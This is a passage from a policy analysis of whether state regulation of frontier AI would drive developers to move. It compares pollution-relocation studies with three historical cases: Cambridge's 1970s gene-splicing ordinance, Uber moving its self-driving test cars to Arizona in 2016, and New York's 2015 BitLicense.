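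Relocating also makes sense only if the lighter rules last. A developer that moved research to Washington State to escape a Californian restriction would lose the benefit if Washington adopted the same restriction or Congress passed a national version. Three states have already adopted similar frontier laws, so a careful company would hesitate to rely on differences between states. A local vote against data centres would worry it less, since thousands of other counties could approve the same project.

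### Where the comparison with factories fails

Most of these studies cover mature industries that compete largely on price. A refinery loses sales if its fuel costs a few cents more than a rival's, but delay would hurt a frontier developer far more than a small extra cost. A carbon price is therefore a poor model for a rule that makes developers wait.

The studies also report averages over hundreds of plants or industries, which can't predict what an individual owner such as Elon Musk will do. An owner who dislikes a state's politics could move his company even if all the predictors favoured staying. Only about five American companies train frontier models, so a single move would relocate about a fifth of them.

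A model is also easier to copy than a factory. Once a developer has trained a model, it can run copies in any state with suitable computers. A state that restricts where training happens might therefore lose some construction and a few technical jobs without changing which models its residents use.

Perhaps the most important difference is how the costs build up. Under the carbon market, a company paid for each extra tonne it emitted, so it could cut its bill by moving a tenth of its production to Texas. The costs of SB 53 are mostly fixed, so a developer that moved a tenth of its research would save almost nothing. A tax on each hour of computing used for training in the state would work much more like the carbon market, because a developer could save money by moving a single training run.

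## What happened when a state or city regulated another new technology?

Most of the factories in the pollution studies belonged to old industries. Three episodes come closer to AI, because a state or city regulated a technology that companies were still racing to develop. Cambridge, Massachusetts, restricted gene splicing in the 1970s, New York began to license virtual-currency businesses in 2015, and California stopped Uber's self-driving cars in 2016. Because of these rules, some experiments left Cambridge, about 15 companies stopped serving New Yorkers, and 16 test cars left California. No leading developer is known to have moved its main research staff because of the rules.

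### Gene splicing in Cambridge

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a gene out of one organism and splice it into another, usually a bacterium that would then copy it. They called the result recombinant DNA. Some worried that an altered microbe might escape and spread disease, and in 1974 many agreed to put off the riskiest experiments. In June 1976 the NIH issued safety guidelines for the research it funded, which ranked laboratories from P1 (the loosest containment) to P4 (the tightest).

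Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory at the time. Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, read about it in a local newspaper and called public hearings. On 7 July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on some gene-splicing experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). The left-wing scientists' group that published it had helped to start the dispute. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the council later extended the moratorium by three months. MIT had the most to lose, according to MIT News, because it had already built its laboratory and its scientists were waiting to begin.

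The council asked a board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor, to study the risks. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) is the fullest history of what followed. The board reported in January 1977 that the possibility of researchers leaving "was never an issue in the deliberations". One Harvard biologist, Carroll Williams, had threatened to move his offices, but only if the university built the new laboratory.

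The council turned the board's advice into an ordinance that banned P4 research, made the NIH guidelines binding and set up a city committee to oversee the universities' own safety committees. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant Molecule Technology* also required each institution to write a manual of its procedures and submit it for review. Melvin Chalfen, the city's health commissioner, knew of no other place in the world with such prohibitions.

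Scientists complained that the rules were holding them back. David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize winner at MIT, wrote to the university's provost that the city forbade work the NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he added. Until Harvard finished its own laboratory, its biologists had to borrow space at MIT, at Cold Spring Harbor in New York, or farther away. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist who feared the rules would delay him, did important gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory.

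Some experiments therefore left Cambridge, but Baltimore stayed at MIT, and Gilbert soon helped to bring a company to the city.

### Did Cambridge's rules attract companies?

Scheffler says the Boston area has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies, and some of the people involved partly credit Cambridge's rules. Phillip Sharp, a Nobel Prize winner who co-founded the drug company Biogen, told GBH News (2026) that the public process had made Cambridge the perfect place for it. Clem, a former city councillor who became a property developer, said companies came "because the rules were established". Both men benefited from the industry's growth and were looking back fifty years, so Biogen's records from the time are better evidence.

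Biogen began looking for an American laboratory in January 1980. As a private company without federal grants, it did not have to follow the NIH guidelines, but it expected to face the city's rules in Cambridge. Those rules applied only to laboratories in the city, so Biogen could have avoided them by locating elsewhere and still sold its drugs in the same places. An investor warned the company about Cambridge's biohazards committee and suggested several neighbouring cities. Biogen told the committee that Cambridge was "only a preference".

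Internal documents that Scheffler found show that being near the universities mattered most to Biogen. Its American scientific advisers insisted on being close to MIT or Harvard, which in practice meant Cambridge. The company's finance chief in Geneva acknowledged that Cambridge's rules were stricter than those elsewhere in the United States. But he had found no suitable site in neighboring Somerville, and officials in Malden, another nearby city, were worried about the work. He wrote that in Cambridge "the battle […] has been fought".

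Biogen's inquiry also revealed that the city had accidentally repealed its rules in 1978. The company helped the city write a new ordinance rather than hope that nobody would restore the old rules. The council passed the ordinance by eight votes to one in April 1981. Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but objected to a full review of its permit every year, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building that the city could then have closed. The council settled for an annual inspection.

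A second company, the Genetics Institute, first tried Somerville and then Boston, neither of which had rules at the time. About 200 Somerville residents turned out to discuss its plans, and the city refused it a permit and considered banning the research. In Boston, neighbours protested against the site it chose, and the city passed an ordinance much like Cambridge's. The Genetics Institute opened a laboratory there, but the site had no room for manufacturing, and the company moved to Cambridge in 1982.

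Lenders also had reason to prefer settled rules. In MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025), Scheffler explains that a bank making a construction loan cares more than a venture capitalist does about whether a factory will still have its permits and sewer access in ten years. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had adopted rules on recombinant DNA. Activists had asked for such rules at first, but by then the requests came from the industry's trade group and property developers.

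In California, by contrast, looser rules appear to have attracted early biotechnology companies. Genentech chose South San Francisco partly because it feared that other communities would demand regulation, and Cetus, based in Berkeley, put its gene-splicing laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville. In 1982 the New York Times attributed the industry's rapid early growth in California to looser rules than those in Massachusetts towns. But when Emeryville passed its own rules, Cetus stayed and hoped that the city would not enforce them.

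Cambridge also had empty land. The city had cleared dozens of acres for a NASA centre in the 1960s, but NASA later gave up the land. According to Banker & Tradesman, Boston Properties had just put up a 240,000-square-foot building there when Biogen approached the developer. A state limit on property taxes, passed in 1980, gave the city another reason to welcome businesses. Even Vellucci came round, telling the head of the Genetics Institute before one hearing that he would "roast" him in public but wanted the company in Cambridge.

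The claim that settled rules attracted companies is therefore partly right. MIT and Harvard brought Biogen and the Genetics Institute to the area, and the rules then made Cambridge look safer than towns where a ban was still possible. This does not show that strict rules draw an industry from other parts of the country. Nobody can know how many companies Cambridge would have attracted if its residents had never objected to the research.

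### Uber's move to Arizona

On 14 December 2016 Uber began offering rides in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos, with staff in the front seats to take over if necessary. California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered it to stop the same day (Reed, 2016). Companies needed a permit to test autonomous cars on California's public roads. The permit cost $150 and required the company to file detailed accident reports (The Verge, 2016).

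Uber refused to apply for a permit. It argued that the rule covered only cars that could drive without a person monitoring them, and that its cars were legally no different from a Tesla using Autopilot (The Christian Science Monitor, *Uber moves self-driving fleet to Arizona after program shut down in California*). On 21 December the DMV revoked the registrations of all 16 cars. Its formal reason was that Uber had not marked them as test vehicles (Thanawala, *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads*, 2016). The DMV also offered to help Uber get a permit, which it said could take less than 72 hours (The Register, *Uber's self-driving cars get kicked out of SF, seek refuge in Arizona*, 2016).

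The next day Uber sent the cars to Arizona by truck (CNNMoney 2016, *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock*). Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had been promoting his state on social media as an alternative (Galvan 2016, *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona*). "California may not want you, but we do," he said. Arizona required no special permit for self-driving cars (Somerville and Sage 2016, *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*).

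This is the clearest case of a company leaving a state because of a rule on a new technology, but Uber moved little more than its cars. It kept its headquarters in San Francisco, and its self-driving engineers, who worked mainly in Pittsburgh with another group in San Francisco, did not move to Arizona. The cars might have gone to Arizona even without the rule. Fortune (2016) noted that Uber already had projects there, and a spokesman would not say whether the company had planned the tests before the dispute.

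The $150 permit fee can't explain the move, since trucking 16 cars to another state costs far more. Uber may have disliked the reporting duties or wanted to avoid conceding that its cars were autonomous. Either way, a rule with a trivial fee led Uber to leave because its cars were so easy to move.

The DMV said that twenty companies, including Google, Tesla and General Motors' Cruise, already had the permits that Uber lacked. Google's self-driving business, Waymo, also tested in Arizona and opened its first commercial taxi service near Phoenix in 2018, but it kept its headquarters in Mountain View, California. Arizona's light rules, dry weather and wide roads probably brought the state work that California might otherwise have had, but they didn't bring it the laboratories.

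In March 2017, less than three months after leaving, Uber gave in and obtained the California permit. It put a couple of cars back on the state's roads but continued to do much of its testing in Arizona.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but its software did not recognise her as a pedestrian crossing its path. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the main cause was the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

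Ducey suspended Uber's tests in Arizona eight days after the crash. Uber let its California permit expire at the end of that month, and in May it closed its Arizona operation after seventeen months. About 300 people had worked there, mostly as test drivers. California gave Uber a new permit in February 2020, but that December the company agreed to sell its self-driving division to a rival, Aurora.

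Some of the risk had moved to Arizona with the cars, a small example of leakage. But California's rule might not have saved Herzberg, because Uber held a Californian permit when the crash happened, and the permit did not require the state to check whether the software could recognise a pedestrian.

### New York's BitLicense

Bitcoin and other virtual currencies are digital tokens that people trade much like money. By 2015 dozens of young companies were exchanging them for dollars or storing them for customers, and some had lost customers' savings. That June, New York became the first state to require a special licence, known as the BitLicense, for these businesses.

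The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Virtual Currencies* is mainly market-based. It applies to business "involving New York or a New York Resident", so an exchange in San Francisco needed a licence to serve a customer in Brooklyn. An applicant paid $5,000, submitted fingerprints from its senior executives and major shareholders, and had to hold as much capital as the department thought necessary. A licensed company also needed written approval before offering any materially new product in New York. These requirements are stricter than those in any of the three state laws on frontier AI.

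Companies already in business had 45 days to apply or leave. ShapeShift, a currency-swapping service, stopped serving New Yorkers within about a week of the final rules (Roberts 2015, in *Bitcoin company ditches New York, blaming new regulations*). By the August deadline at least ten others had followed, including the exchanges Kraken, Bitfinex and Poloniex (Roberts 2015, in *Behind the “exodus” of bitcoin startups from New York*). CoinDesk's *BitLicense at 5* (2020) put the total at 15.

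Kraken said that the licence's price "exceeds the market opportunity of servicing New York residents", which is almost exactly the reason a simple calculation of costs and profits would suggest. That opportunity was unusually small because Kraken did not let Americans trade in dollars at the time, as Finance Magnates' *Bitfinex, Kraken Latest to Pull out of NY* noted.

Applying was expensive for a start-up. Coinsetter's chief executive told Roberts that his company had spent nearly $50,000, and Bitstamp's chief legal officer put its cost at about $100,000. *Crypto Wash Trading* (2021), an academic study of exchanges, gives a range of $20,000 to $100,000, but takes it from a 2015 source, so it is a weak independent check. These figures exclude the yearly cost of complying and the capital companies had to set aside.

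Most of the well-known companies that withdrew were already based outside New York, so they stopped serving New Yorkers without moving their headquarters. Kraken was in San Francisco, Bitfinex was in Hong Kong, and ShapeShift was a Swiss company that operated from Denver. Another company, Unbank, shut its bitcoin cash machines in the state, according to WAMC, a public radio station. Roberts wrote that some companies with headquarters in New York left in "literal moving trucks", but he didn't name them.

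Most of the best-funded companies stayed. Twenty-two companies had applied for licences by mid-August, and Coinbase, Circle and itBit were among those that kept serving the state. Coinsetter's chief executive disliked the rules but thought a licence might reassure customers.

New York was then very slow to issue licences. Fortune's *New York Set Its Sights on Being a Global Bitcoin Hub* (2016) reports that the process was left in limbo when the state's chief financial regulator departed soon after finishing the rules. A CoinDesk list shows only four BitLicenses by the end of 2017. Bitstamp applied in 2015 and received its licence in April 2019. Companies that met the original deadline could keep operating while they waited, so the delay was worst for newcomers. In May 2018 ShapeShift's chief executive, Erik Voorhees, called the BitLicense "an absolute failure" (Wieczner 2018).

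New York has since approved more companies. By June 2020 it had approved 25, including six trust companies under separate banking rules. Mastercard received a BitLicense in 2026, according to the Nilson Report (2026), and Chambers' *Blockchain & Crypto-Assets 2026* (2026) lists Strike and Galaxy Digital as other recent licensees. The trading firm B2C2 had also received a license by early December (Jones 2026, in *B2C2 secures New York BitLicense for institutional crypto trading*).

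This growth seems to come from new companies rather than returning ones. None of the ten companies that Roberts listed as leaving in August 2015 is among the licensees named in these reports, though the reports don't name every licensee, so one of the ten could have returned. Some large exchanges still don't serve New York. Binance.US, for example, did not in September 2026, but it did not serve Texas or Ohio either, so the BitLicense may not be the main reason.

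### What the BitLicense did to investment

The best study of the BitLicense, *Regulation, information asymmetries and the funding of new ventures* (Aquilina, Cornelli and Sanchez del Villar, 2024), is about funding. It compares virtual-currency companies based in New York with companies in other states, matched on features such as age, line of business and the chief executive's education. The matched sample had 152 companies.

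Before the BitLicense, the two groups raised money at a similar pace. Two years afterwards, the New York companies had raised about 1.4 times as much as the others. Start-ups gained the most, and the largest increases in investment came from foreign investors and investors new to virtual currency. Aquilina and colleagues think the disclosure rules made it easier for outsiders to tell a sound company from a bad one.

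This is evidence against the prediction that the BitLicense would ruin New York's industry, but it has weaknesses. When the researchers controlled for more features of each company, the average gain was no longer statistically significant, although the extra gain for young companies was significant. They also sorted companies by headquarters, while the rule applied based on whom companies served. A Californian exchange with New York customers needed a licence, while a New York company that only wrote software did not. The gain may therefore reflect something else that was helping New York at the time. A general boom in the big technology states is a less likely explanation, because the researchers found no similar gain when they ran the test on California.

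The study does not measure what New Yorkers lost when exchanges stopped serving them. It also can't show whether companies moved into or out of the state, because relocation was too rare. Only 2.5 percent of the American companies in federal records of private fundraising moved during the period.

### Comparing the three cases

| | Cambridge, 1977 | New York, 2015 | California, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
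| Type of rule | Location-based | Mainly market-based | Location-based |
| Main burden | Containment rules and a ban on P4 research | Licence, capital and approval of new products | $150 permit and accident reports |
| Customers lost by leaving | None | Those in a state with 6 percent of Americans | None at the testing stage |
| Easiest thing to move | A single experiment | Nothing; companies blocked customers | Test cars |
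| What left | Some experiments, mostly for a short time | Services of about 15 companies | 16 cars |
| What stayed | Scientists, and later companies | Most of the best-funded companies | Headquarters, engineers and most competitors |

The cost of complying was a poor predictor of what left. California's rule was by far the cheapest to comply with, but it produced the only clearly documented departure, when Uber trucked its test cars out of the state. Cambridge's rule was among the strictest in the world, and almost no one moved because of it. As with factories, ease of moving mattered more. Uber could test its cars on any suitable road, while Biogen's advisers insisted on staying near MIT and Harvard.

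Whether a company stayed in New York after the state introduced the BitLicense seems to have depended on how much the market was worth to it. Spending $100,000 on a licence made sense for Coinbase, which wanted customers in every state, but not for an exchange with little American business. A frontier developer has far more to lose in New York than Kraken did. But the BitLicense shows that a state can keep its leading companies and still leave its residents with fewer products, in some cases for more than a decade.

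Approval rules can also cause long delays. New York's department was supposed to decide within 90 days of receiving a complete application, but it could extend that period, and some applicants waited years. A similar wait would cost a frontier developer far more than the fee.

People remember these three cases because something dramatic happened in them, so they are not a fair sample of state and local rules. Scheffler mentions that Ann Arbor, Michigan, tried to regulate gene splicing before Cambridge did, but few people tell that story. The twenty companies that got California permits attracted much less attention than the one that refused. A list of famous cases will tend to exaggerate how often rules cause an exodus or a boom.

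Permissive laws that achieve little are just as easy to forget. Wyoming passed a series of laws to attract virtual-currency companies, and the law firm Carlton Fields recommended the state as a model for New York in *New York's Relaxed BitLicense Could Still Take Lessons From Wyoming's Permissive Approach*. But Aquilina and colleagues found no sustained rise in venture funding in Wyoming.
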